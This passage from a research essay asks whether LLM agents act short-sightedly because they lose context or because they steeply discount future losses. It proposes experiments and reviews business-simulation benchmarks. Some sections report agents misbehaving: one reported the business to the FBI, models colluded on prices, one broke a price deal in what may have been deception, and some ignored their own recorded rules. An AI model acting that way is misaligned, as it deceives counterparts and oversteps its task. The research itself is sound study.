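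In *The model that learned to worry*, a blog post about Cognition's findings, fischerafael writes that the model underestimated its remaining tokens and gave precise but wrong figures. According to the post, Cognition's remedy was to enable a million-token context window. If this worked, it supports the explanation that the model acted short-sightedly because it thought it was running out of room, since a larger limit changes how much room the model thinks it has without adding any facts about the task.

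These are one customer's observations of one model, and no published experiment supports them. Newer models may behave differently. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to leave running overnight, but this is an endorsement on Anthropic's own website, not a test of whether the model hurries.

An agent may reasonably hurry if it wrongly believes that little of its budget is left. Suppose that shipping in full means moving stock from a second warehouse, which takes thirty calls, while shipping short takes two. An agent that thinks it has ten calls left will ship short even if it cares about next month as much as today. An agent could also make the mistake of assuming that nothing matters after its run ends. The wholesaler's goal covers the whole year, so the $300 still counts after the agent has stopped.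 In the formula from Hula and colleagues, an agent that makes this mistake sets H to 0 for every date after the expected end. Because that date stays fixed, the agent's plans remain consistent, unlike those of an agent whose horizon moves.

An agent that hurries because it expects to run out of context can look like one that has lost context, because both make more errors as the history grows. The timing differs when the harness compacts the history. A hurrying agent makes errors just before compaction and should recover once it has room again, while an agent whose summary leaves out the email makes them afterwards. A more direct test is to change only the number of remaining tokens stated in the prompt. If the agent ships short when told it has 5,000 left and in full when told it has 500,000, the expected end is affecting its choice. This test would also distinguish hurrying from the habit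 that Xia and colleagues saw in search agents, which gave up early as failed attempts accumulated.

### The loss may never arrive

Even a perfectly patient agent should give less weight to a loss that might not happen. Lattimore and Hutter note that one can justify exponential discounting by assuming that the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. The weight γᵗ is then the chance of surviving t steps.

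The same arithmetic applies to the customer. If the customer has a 5% chance of going out of business each day, there is a 21% chance that it will survive to cut its orders in thirty days. The expected loss is then $64, and shipping short is the right choice. Under the definition used here, the agent is not short-sighted, because its stated goal favours the saving. An observer who assumed the loss was certain would wrongly infer a γ of 0.95.

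Shipping short makes financial sense only if the customer has more than about a 3.6% chance of disappearing each day, which is very high. For a customer with a 10% chance of disappearing within a year, the expected loss is still $297. A more plausible explanation is that the agent doubts the threat. If it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that the customer means it, the expected loss is below $100, whether the reaction is due in three days or thirty. This doubt doesn't grow with delay, so a researcher can tell it apart from discounting by varying the date.

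A designer can also count the same risk twice. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a model of the environment can already include the danger that a delayed reward never comes, so a separate discount is unnecessary. If a simulation removes customers at 5% a day and the designer also sets γ to 0.95 to account for the same risk, the $300 loss counts as only about $14. An agent trained this way would be too impatient, even though each setting looks sensible on its own.

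The case for this cause rests more on theory than on tests of language models. Questionnaires about money can't settle it, because a model that prefers $20,000 in six months to $100,000 in ten years may be impatient or may doubt that anyone will pay the later sum. A developer could tell these apart by making the loss certain without changing its date, for example by replacing the customer's threat with a signed contract that imposes a $300 penalty in thirty days. An agent that had doubted the threat would now ship the full order, while a steep discounter would still ship less. The developer should also ask the agent beforehand how likely the loss is. If the agent gives a low estimate and has evidence about the customer to support it, it needs no correction. Without such evidence, a low estimate would suggest a forecasting error like those in the previous section.

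## Which experiments would tell the two apart?

In everyday work, old warnings tend to be about distant losses, so lost context and steep discounting cause errors in the same cases. In a simulation, the researcher can set the age of the customer's warning and the time until the loss independently.

### Crossing the age of the warning with the delay of the loss

In the main experiment, the wholesaler's agent handles 60 turns of routine orders. On the last turn, it can save $100 by shipping less than the customer ordered. The customer has warned that a short delivery will cost the wholesaler $300, either one day or thirty days later. The harness keeps only the latest 20 turns in the prompt, along with a fixed-length section of notes that the agent has saved. The warning arrives either 5 turns before the decision, in which case the agent can still see it, or 50 turns before, in which case the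 agent can see it only if it is still in the agent's notes. Combining the two delays with the two warning times gives four versions of the task, or cells.

A longer prompt could itself cause errors, so the amount of text has to stay constant. To keep it constant, the researcher writes a harmless email of the same length from the same customer and swaps the positions of the two emails. At 40 turns a day, an email from 50 turns ago is little more than a day old, so the swap hardly changes how old the email is in days. In every condition, the simulation runs well past day thirty, and the agent's instructions set profit over the year as its goal.

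A patient agent ships in full whenever it has the warning. An agent that discounts the future with a γ of 0.95 per day, and still has the warning in its notes, values the loss at $285 when it is one day away and at about $64 when it is thirty days away.

| | Loss after 1 day | Loss after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Warning 5 turns old | Both agents ship in full | Only the discounter ships short |
| Warning 50 turns old | Only the agent that lost the warning ships short | Both agents ship short |

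The top-right and bottom-left cells can separate the two explanations, but the bottom-right cell, which is closest to ordinary long-running work, can't. Notes matter because, without them, any agent would lose the older warning, whatever its discount rate, and errors in the bottom row would only confirm that the context window drops old text.

A fifth version, with no warning, shows what the agent does by default. If it still ships the full order, perhaps because it was trained to fill orders, losing the email cannot cause an error. The researcher then needs a scenario in which the loss the email warns about is harder to guess.

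Experiments that vary several factors in combination are practical with agents. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* describes a test modelled on the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which an agent could eat a treat or keep waiting. The test covered 64 combinations of personality, social setting and rules about self-questioning, with 300 runs of each, or 19,200 in total. It did not vary the age of a fact.

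Changing one component can also give a clean result. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), agents played puzzle games for 200 to 400 actions, with or without an external store of their commitments. They almost always abandoned their plans without the store and never did with it, while a second type of error stayed at zero. But each condition had only three runs, and one of the three without the store gave no usable measurement.

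### The regression and the number of runs

A regression can estimate both effects and their interaction:

short = β₀ + β₁ × old + β₂ × distant + β₃ × (old × distant) + u + error

Here "short" is 1 if the agent ships short and 0 if it doesn't, "old" is 1 for the 50-turn warning, and "distant" is 1 for the thirty-day loss. β₁ is the rise in the error rate when the warning is old but the loss is near, and β₂ is the rise when the loss is distant but the warning is recent. β₃ is the error rate in the bottom-right cell minus the rate expected if the two separate effects simply added together. A linear model is convenient because the coefficients of the more usual logistic regression become infinite when a cell contains only errors or no errors.

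All runs of one scenario (a particular customer, product and kind of loss) share the term u. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such a term, called a random intercept, for groups of related test questions. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of runs on different scenarios. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment with 36 programming tasks and 13 repeats of each. This resemblance multiplied the variance of the average by 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, 13 repeats of a task provided little more information than a single run.

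Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of scenarios n needed to compare two conditions, A and B:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and K is the number of runs per scenario in each condition. ω² is the variance between scenarios in the true difference, and the two σ² terms are the variances between runs of one scenario. The first factor is about 7.85 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

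A rough plan can assume that the scenarios' true error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 between cells. Then ω² is 1/12 and each σ² is 1/6. The table gives the number of scenarios this implies for a difference of 20 percentage points. The interaction needs twice as many scenarios because it compares four cells.

| Runs per scenario in each cell | Scenarios for β₁ or β₂ | Scenarios for β₃ | Total runs for β₃ |
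|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 164 | 656 |
| 2 | 50 | 99 | 792 |
| 4 | 33 | 66 | 1,056 |

A sensible size is therefore 100 scenarios, each run twice in each of the four cells, for a total of 800 runs. If scenarios are easy to write, it would be more efficient to use more of them with a single run each. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can check such a plan for two conditions by simulation when the same items are hard in both.

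The researcher should not lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to make the runs agree. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of zero rounds every underlying rate to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. The researcher should also randomise the order of the two options and include that order in the regression, since several models in earlier tests chose by position.

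### Restating the warning just before the choice

Both agents ship less than the full amount in the bottom-right cell. Restating the warning in that cell should make the agent that had lost it ship in full, while the agent that steeply discounts the future should still ship less.

A reminder can also change behaviour without restoring any information. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested formatting instructions, such as ending a reply with a set phrase. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed them 89.3% of the time, but only 72.2% of the time when the prompt also contained five maths problems. Compliance rose to 100% in a third version, which put the instruction under a heading that called it important and closed with a reminder. The instruction was in the prompt in every version, so the reminder didn't restore anything the model had lost. Emphasis probably explains much of the gain, though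 the third version also left out the writing task that had originally come with the instruction, so the model had less to do.

A line such as "Important: remember the customer's warning" could therefore make even a steep discounter ship in full, because it reads like an order. The researcher should copy the run just before the decision and give the copies three different endings:

- no added text;
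- an irrelevant reminder of the same length, such as the customer's new delivery gate;
- the warning in neutral words, with its date, the amount and the delay, and no advice about what to do.

The main comparison is between the neutral warning and the irrelevant reminder, but the copy without added text is also needed because filler can apparently shift an agent's behaviour too. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) continued the same agent histories with no added text, with neutral filler, or with an instruction to commit to one strategy. Their score for how much the number of steps varied between runs was 0.112 with no added text, 0.132 with filler and 0.095 with the instruction. The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with filler but by only 15% compared with no text, and the smaller difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

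The researcher should also restate the warning in the top row, where the agent read it only five turns earlier. Because the email is still in the agent's context there, an improvement would suggest that the reminder works by emphasis, or that the agent had the email but used it poorly.

### Raising the loss

As the loss grows, the discounter should switch to shipping in full at a predictable point. When the loss is thirty days away, it ships short at $450 and in full once the loss exceeds its break-even point of about $466. An agent that has lost the warning never sees the new figure, so it keeps shipping short whether the loss is $3,000 or $30,000.

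For this to work, the larger figure must appear only in the warning. If the order form in the current prompt also showed a bigger account, the agent could infer that more was at stake. A sliding window is safer than a summary because a summary may keep a dramatic threat.

An agent that ships short at every amount may have lost the warning, or it may plan only twenty days ahead and so ignore even $30,000 on day thirty. The researcher can separate these two by repeating the test with a warning that is only five turns old. A patient agent that had lost the warning will then ship in full at every amount from $300 up, while an agent with the short planning horizon will still ship short at every amount.

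Real models may answer too irregularly to have a clean switching point, as most of those that Tak and colleagues tested did. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used a measure that tolerates such irregular answers. They offered Qwen3-32B a sum now or between 1 and 100 times as much later, at twelve delays from an hour to ten years. For each delay they calculated

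m\* = exp(Σ wᵢ × qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of answers that took the immediate sum at the i-th multiple, and wᵢ is the width of the logarithmic scale that this multiple represents. The result m\* estimates the multiple at which the model is indifferent, using all its answers and not just one flip. Its average across the delays was 2.67. For the wholesaler's discounter, m\* at thirty days should be about 4.66.

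Mráz and Shenk also multiplied both sums by the same factor, from 0.3 to 8, which separates the effect of their ratio from that of their size. In the wholesaler example, this would mean comparing a $100 saving and a $466 loss with a $1,000 saving and a $4,660 loss. A pure discounter is at its break-even point in both cases. If an agent is more patient with the larger amounts, that is evidence of noisy forecasting.

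### Asking what the agent expects, in a copied run

An agent's switching point shows only the product of the loss it expects and the weight it gives that loss. A researcher could separate the two by asking the agent what loss it expects. If an agent switches at a saving of $64, discounting is a plausible explanation if it expects to lose $300, but not if it expects to lose only $64, since it is then giving the loss full weight.

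Asking the agent the question can change its choice. In the marshmallow experiment, agents required to question themselves had 42% higher odds of eating in any given minute than agents for whom self-questioning was optional. So the researcher should save the complete state of the run just before the decision and make copies, letting one choose as usual while another only answers the question. Some simulators can already save a run's state. For example, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated wholesaler that can replay a run from any morning.

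The question should cover both options equally, for example "What do you expect each option to lead to over the next sixty days, with amounts and dates?" An agent that has lost the warning should leave out the $300 loss or guess in general terms that customers will be unhappy, while one that steeply discounts the future should state the loss correctly.

A correct answer is still ambiguous, because the question can prompt the model to look back at an email that had no influence on its choice. A third copy can help by answering the question before it chooses. If the third copy ships in full while the first ships short, the question probably made the agent notice the email or work out its consequence, and steep discounting is unlikely to have been the problem. If both ship short and the third has just written that the loss will be $300, discounting remains possible, but so does a failure to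 act on a correct conclusion. Because each copy involves some randomness, the researcher has to run many copies of each kind and compare how often they ship short.

### Offering a binding commitment in advance

Thirty days before the shipment, the harness could offer to lock the order so that the agent can't reduce it later. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 still plans to ship in full at that point. If it foresees that it will change its mind on the day, it should accept the lock and pay up to about $18 for it, the difference between the values it places on the loss and the saving when the lock is offered. The exponential agent with γ = 0.95 values the saving at about $21 and the loss at about $14, so it already wants to ship short and should refuse the lock.

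A refusal therefore does not rule out discounting, and even a hyperbolic agent may refuse if it does not foresee that its preferences will reverse. Ericson and Laibson (2018) make the general point in *Intertemporal Choice* that agents who favor the present do not necessarily want commitment. The noisy forecaster described earlier also has no reason to bind itself.

Accepting the lock is ambiguous too, because a patient agent that knows about its 20-turn window may want the lock if it expects to forget the warning. The researcher can remove this motive by promising to restate the warning on the day of the shipment, and then doing so. The patient agent then has no reason to pay for the lock, but an agent that discounts hyperbolically still does.

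A second offer can help show why an agent refuses a lock. According to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), people who know they will face temptation value a way to commit themselves in advance, while people who knowingly discount because the future is uncertain prefer flexibility. People who recognise neither problem are unlikely to pay for either. The wholesaler's agent could choose between a lock, an equally priced right to change the order later, and keeping its money. This is still the weakest of the four tests for the main question, because it can identify only discounters that are inconsistent and aware of it.

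### What probes of internal activations could add

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Researchers could train one on other scenarios to detect, just before the model decides, whether its prompt contains a threatened loss. If the probe detects the loss just before a short shipment, the information at least reached the model's internal state. The test would be most useful when the email is in the context window but the agent's written reasoning doesn't mention it.

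A probe might also detect that something is missing. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on Qwen3.5-9B that partly did this. With the full context, it ranked 78% of pairs of decision points correctly. When the researchers cut the prompt to the task's opening and the two latest exchanges, about a quarter of the original text, it still ranked 76% correctly.

A probe can be highly accurate even if it has found the wrong concept or the model doesn't use the information. Mráz and Shenk trained probes to separate short-term from long-term answers in Qwen3-32B. The probes were 96 to 99% accurate on new questions with explicit time words and 77 to 84% accurate on questions without them. But long-term answers also tended to be more abstract and preventive, so the probes could have detected those qualities instead. In a smaller Qwen3 model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read time preference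 best at layer 26 but change it best at layers 19 to 22.

Shared text can also mislead a researcher. Mehta and Datta found that agents whose internal states were similar across runs also behaved more consistently, but most of this relationship disappeared once they accounted for the text each run had retrieved. Similar states also didn't predict correct answers. A probe for the customer's warning could likewise detect the email's wording rather than whether the model expects a loss, so the researcher should compare the probe with a classifier given only the prompt.

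Steering, which changes the activations, gives stronger evidence about causes. When Mráz and Shenk pushed Qwen3-32B towards long-term answers at one layer, the multiple of the immediate reward that it required for waiting fell from an average of 2.67 to 1.12. Pushing the other way raised it to 8.34. A random vector of the same size had smaller effects with no consistent direction. These results come from the strongest settings, where the added vector was more than a third as large as the activations.

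In the wholesaler example, steering towards the long term should make an agent that discounts the future steeply ship in full when it has the warning, but should have little effect on an agent that doesn't know of any future loss. Even this result wouldn't prove that a steep discount rate caused the original error, because giving the future more weight could also offset the agent's doubt about the customer's threat. Only researchers with access to the model's internals can run this experiment.

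### Checking the method on agents with known causes

Before applying these tests to an agent whose problem is unknown, the researcher should check that the tests identify known problems. The simplest check uses two short programs. One doesn't discount future losses, but it sees only the latest 20 turns and has no notes. The other sees the full history but multiplies each future loss by 0.95 for every day of delay. If the tests can't tell these programs apart, they won't distinguish lost context from steep discounting in language models.

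The next step is to build the same pair from a language model. For the patient agent, the researcher picks a model that reliably ships in full when given a recent warning and a thirty-day loss, then limits it to the 20-turn window. For the discounter, the researcher gives the model the whole history and writes a discount rate into its instructions. In a similar exercise in *EconEvals* (2025), models had to choose between sums now and later using an interest rate of 1 to 20% stated in the prompt. An agent that follows a written formula may behave more consistently than one that learned impatience in training, so a steered model or one trained on discounted rewards would be a useful third example.

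A colleague who doesn't know which agent is which should then classify the runs by a rule fixed in advance. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends recording the results in a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true cause. The researcher needs the reverse, the probability of each cause given the label, which also depends on how common each cause is. Suppose the tests correctly label 95% of forgetful agents and 80% of discounters, and mislabel the rest as the other kind. If the two kinds are equally common, a "discounting" label is right 94% of the time. If only one agent in ten is a discounter, the label is right 64% of the time.

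The known agents should also vary in strength. A discounter with a γ of 0.99 values the $300 loss at $222 after thirty days, so it ships in full in all four cells, as a patient agent would. Raising the saving to $250 would reveal the discounting. *Ten simple rules* warns that two models can behave differently at some parameter values and identically at others.

This check tests the method under the best conditions, because the researcher knows that one of the two labels is right. If an agent is short-sighted for a third reason, a method with only two labels will still assign it one of them. The set of known agents should therefore include some with other causes, such as a planner that looks only twenty days ahead, and the rule should allow the answer "neither".

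### Reading mixed results

An agent can have both problems, and the interaction then shows how they combine. The table gives the coefficients for agents that always err in the named cells and never err in the others.

| Where the agent ships short | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both old-warning cells | 1 | 0 | 0 | Lost context |
| Both thirty-day cells | 0 | 1 | 0 | Discounting or a short planning horizon |
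| Every cell except recent warning, near loss | 1 | 1 | −1 | Both problems, each enough to cause an error |
| Only old warning, distant loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both problems, neither enough alone |
| All four cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | Another cause |

The fourth pattern can arise because the agent multiplies the loss it expects by a discount weight. Suppose its γ is 0.97 and its notes keep only a vague version of an old warning, which leads it to expect a loss of $150. If the warning is old and the loss is near, the agent values the loss at about $146. If the warning is recent and the loss is distant, it values the loss at $120. It ships in full in both cases. If the warning is old and the loss is distant, the value falls to $60 and the agent ships short. Correcting either the notes or the discounting would be enough to make it ship in full.

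In the third pattern, restating the warning has no effect in the bottom-right cell, because discounting alone still causes the error there. A researcher who tested only that cell would wrongly conclude that the agent had lost no context. Restating the warning when the loss is one day away would reveal the mistake.

When the error rate is between 0 and 100%, the researcher has to examine individual runs. If half the runs with an old warning end in a short shipment, the notes may have preserved the warning in the other half. The researcher can check whether the errors occur only in runs where the warning is missing from the final prompt. This comparison is only suggestive, because runs with good notes may differ in other ways, so the randomised restatement should count for more.

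The tests may also give conflicting results. If the agent correctly reports the $300 loss in a copied run, but a neutral restatement makes it ship in full, the agent probably had access to the email but used it poorly. If the agent reports the loss, but neither a restatement nor a $3,000 loss changes its choice, a γ of 0.95 can't explain that choice. The cause could be a shorter planning horizon, a much steeper discount rate or a failure to act on its own conclusion.

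Several controls for other causes, such as exact figures, a signed penalty clause and a generous token budget, are easy to build into every condition of the experiment. But if the agent errs at work and not in the experiment, one of the causes these controls removed may be responsible, and the researcher then has to remove the controls one at a time to find out.

| Other cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
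|---|---|---|
| Email present but poorly used | Widen the window to 60 turns | Errors with the old warning persist although it is in the prompt |
| No lookahead | Spell out what the shortcut will cost and when | Errors stop although the agent already had the email |
| Short planning horizon | Recent warning, $3,000 loss on day thirty | Still ships short, but ships in full if the loss comes within the horizon |
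| Conclusion not carried out | Have the harness place the order the agent's reasoning recommends | Errors stop |
| Expects its run to end | Change only the stated number of remaining tokens | Ships short when told that few remain |
| Doubts the threat | Replace the threat with a signed $300 penalty on the same date | Errors stop |
| Noisy forecast | Give the exact loss and more time to reason | Errors become rarer |
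| Likes or dislikes short shipments in themselves | Remove the later loss, then vary the saving | Refuses a clear saving, or ships short for none |

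## What do existing tests of long-running agents show?

Four benchmarks put language models in charge of a business for months of simulated time. None varies how old a fact is independently of how delayed its consequences are, so none can directly separate lost context from steep discounting. Their logs are still useful because they record what information agents had when they made particular mistakes.

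*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a vending machine. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has them run a startup for a year, and *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has them run a software company for 500 days. In SMB Bench, which Bansal and colleagues built, they run a simulated fresh-produce wholesaler for 90 days.

| Benchmark | What stays in the prompt | What the agent can look up again | What the researchers varied |
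|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Latest 30,000 tokens | Emails, stock levels, its own notes | Window size, starting cash, daily fee |
| YC-Bench | Latest 20 turns and all notes | Each client's successes and failures | Window size |
| CEO-Bench | Current week and a memory file | A database of 19 tables | Length of the run, competitors, harness |
| SMB Bench | Current morning and a notebook | Sales, orders and supplier records | Whether short deliveries reduce later orders |

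The third column matters because a fact may still be available elsewhere after the message containing it is deleted. An agent that has forgotten how a customer reacted to a short delivery can often find out from the order records, if it checks them.

### Do agents fail when the window fills up?

In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It orders stock by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson report five runs for each of nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended.

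The paper's abstract says that these breakdowns do not seem to stem from memory limits, because failures show no clear correlation with the point at which the context window fills. The evidence is a comparison of two averages for each model:

| Model | Day sales stopped | Day the window filled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
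| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

This comparison is a reasonable test of whether growing input length causes the failures. The input stops growing once the window is full, so a failure 51 days later needs another explanation. Truncation could be that explanation, because it only begins when the window is full. For example, a supplier's terms that Claude 3.5 Sonnet read on day 40 might not drop out until day 90, and losing them could cause a failure on day 102. Only the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped before the window filled, are evidence against truncation. Even for these two models, the averages could hide individual runs in which sales stopped after the window filled.

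The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, but with only nine models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so this is weak evidence for or against a link. Leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the correlation to 0.81. That model's average and worst scores are identical, which suggests that its row describes a single run. Even the higher correlation could arise without truncation causing the failures, because a model that writes more each day fills its window sooner and also uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer days.

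The traces are more informative. Usually, the failing agent read that a delivery was due on a certain date and tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived. When this produced an error, it pursued an imaginary problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed and tried to report the $2 fee to the FBI. The agents had received the delivery date and the error message recently, so truncation is an unlikely cause. Discounting does not fit either, because the agents tried to restock too early after misunderstanding their situation, and they gained nothing by it.

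### Does a larger window help?

Backlund and Petersson ran agents based on GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse, although they used their memory tools about as often. Larger windows should have improved results if truncation were the main problem, but the test covered only one older model, with five runs per setting.

He and colleagues tested four newer models with the latest 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns kept in context. Three did best with 30 turns. Of these, GPT-5.4 Mini finished with 123% more money than with 20 turns, and Gemini 3 Flash with 27% more. GPT-5.4 did best with 20. With 30 turns, it never learned to combine several commands in one turn, and the rate at which it got through tasks fell by more than 60%. All four models did worse with more turns than their best setting.

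The gains from 20 to 30 turns fit the lost-context account. The later declines look more like what Xia and colleagues found in search agents, where old attempts in the history made results worse. Both effects may be present, since a larger window can keep a useful fact and still make the agent less efficient. A fixed discount rate predicts neither change. Each setting had only three runs, so the location of the peak is uncertain.

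Vending-Bench 2 has a larger context window than the original Vending-Bench, at about 69,000 tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. It also adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says each model runs the business for a full year, five times, and is scored on its average final balance. Andon Labs, which created both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

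Current models have also played a competitive version, in which three machines on the same street competed for customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Because of the competition, this figure is not directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. That could be a short-sighted attempt to win sales or a profitable deception, and the final balances do not show which.

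### Notes as a substitute for memory

YC-Bench tests agents' use of notes more directly. The harness keeps only the latest 20 turns, but it puts the agent's notes into every prompt. The agent starts with $200,000 and chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and pays wages. About a third of the clients are adversarial. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples, so the agent will almost certainly miss the deadline and pay a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward.

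Of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of $1.27 million after three runs. Seven finished below their starting cash on average. He and colleagues call note use the strongest predictor of success. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between final funds and notes written per 100 turns is about 0.66, but there are large exceptions:

| Model | Notes per 100 turns | Average final funds |
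|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | $1.27 million |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 | $1.21 million |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | $394,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | $103,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.4 | $14,000 |

A capable model may both write more notes and choose better contracts, so the correlation does not show that notes caused the success. Running Claude Opus 4.6 without its notes would be a better test.

An agent can recover the most important fact at any time, because one command returns every client's record of successes and failures, although the paper describes notes as the only way to keep information after truncation. Even so, in two thirds of the runs the notes named no client to avoid, and half the models accepted adversarial contracts more often than if they had chosen at random. Some of these agents may have forgotten earlier failures, and others may never have noticed the pattern.

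Steep discounting does not explain well why agents accept these contracts. All contracts pay on completion, so a bad client offers no early gain that would attract an impatient agent. Discounting could better explain why most models spread their work among many clients. Working repeatedly for one client eventually halves the effort its contracts need, and an agent that always takes the best-paid contract today gives up that saving. The system prompt explains this benefit on every turn, so the agents had not lost the information. They may have given the later saving little weight or never worked out how large it would be.

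Some agents broke rules that were still in their notes. On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it should take one task at a time and check that each was feasible. On turn 8, it accepted four tasks without inspecting them. Truncation cannot explain this, because the rule was one turn old and also in the prompt. But the system prompt told agents to run several tasks at once when possible, so the model may have been following that instruction instead of its own rule. In a clearer case, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a contract from a client it had blacklisted.

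Other benchmarks show how notes can fail. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never read one back, and the harness did not load notes automatically. In SMB Bench, the software rejects any note longer than 4,000 bytes and returns an instruction to save it in parts. Gemini 4 Argon tended to rewrite its whole notebook at once, and it recovered on the same day from only 44% of 1,949 rejected notes, compared with 91 to 100% for the other models. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving anything, and those runs scored far below its average for the same tasks.

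This is the most direct evidence in the four benchmarks that losing information hurts an agent, but the runs being compared may have differed in other ways. For example, a run that was already going badly might have produced longer notes, and so more rejections.

### Does a shorter run remove the problem?

In CEO-Bench, an agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It pays for advertising and development immediately, but this spending can take weeks to affect revenue and reputation. The harness clears the history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only the system prompt and a memory file that the agent can edit.

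Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million) finished above $1 million in their best run. A simple program with fixed prices made $15.8 million, though the researchers had searched for settings that worked well in the simulation.

Chen and colleagues then cut the run to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash over that period. None of the models tested finished above its starting balance. They conclude that models struggle even with short-term goals. If so, neither losing old information nor discounting distant consequences can fully explain the failures.

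The shorter run reduces both lost context and the effect of discounting but doesn't remove either. It still includes seven weekly deletions, and with a γ of 0.95 per day, an outcome 50 days away keeps about 8% of its weight. A company with no customers also has to spend money before it can earn any, so finishing below $1 million may not be a mistake. Running the fixed-price program for the same 50 days would give a fairer standard.

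In CEO-Bench, agents must also forecast every week how much cash they will have four weeks later. During the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, three models that went bankrupt in every run. These results suggest that poor forecasts contribute to the weaker models' failures. Poor forecasts can make a patient agent look impatient, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model. However, the comparison covers only five models, and erratic spending also makes an agent's cash harder to predict.

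Earnings also depended on the harness. Claude Fable 5 earned less in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less in Codex. Both models took fewer turns per simulated day in these tools. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' system prompts, which are written for software engineering, are responsible. A discount rate fixed in a model's weights could not explain the difference, because each model had the same weights in both harnesses.

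### A wholesaler whose customers react to short deliveries

SMB Bench is the closest of the four to the $100 saving example. Its agent buys fruit and vegetables for walk-in shoppers and six regular business customers. If stock is too low to fill a customer's order, the agent can have the missing goods bought locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, and it can make this a standing instruction, called cover. Without cover, the customer receives a short delivery and 5% compensation for the missing goods.

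Each of six businesses runs in three versions. In the normal version, short deliveries have no further effect. In the customer-loss version, customers respond to short deliveries by ordering less, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls cut their order volume by two thirds. The supplier-shock version adds a cheap supplier that becomes unreliable from day 21. All three versions look identical on the first morning. Customers don't warn the agent, so it has to infer their reaction from the order records.

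Bansal and colleagues completed 859 runs with 16 models. The average profits below cover all three versions:

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program based on expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

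The fixed rule beat 13 of the 16 models. It keeps no notes and uses the past 14 days of sales to order enough to last until the next delivery plus a day and a half. A buyer can therefore do fairly well without remembering anything older than two weeks. The rule also doesn't plan far ahead, although the researchers who wrote it knew how the simulation worked and could build their own foresight into it.

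If agents learned from the delayed loss, their cover should rise more in customer-loss runs than in normal ones. The researchers measured the rise between day 14 and day 88. The extra rise in customer-loss runs was not statistically distinguishable from zero for any of the 15 models with this data, but the estimates are imprecise because each model had only 18 runs of each kind. For Claude Fable 5.2, the extra rise was 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 44. Gemini 4 Argon already had full cover by day 14, so its cover could not rise further.

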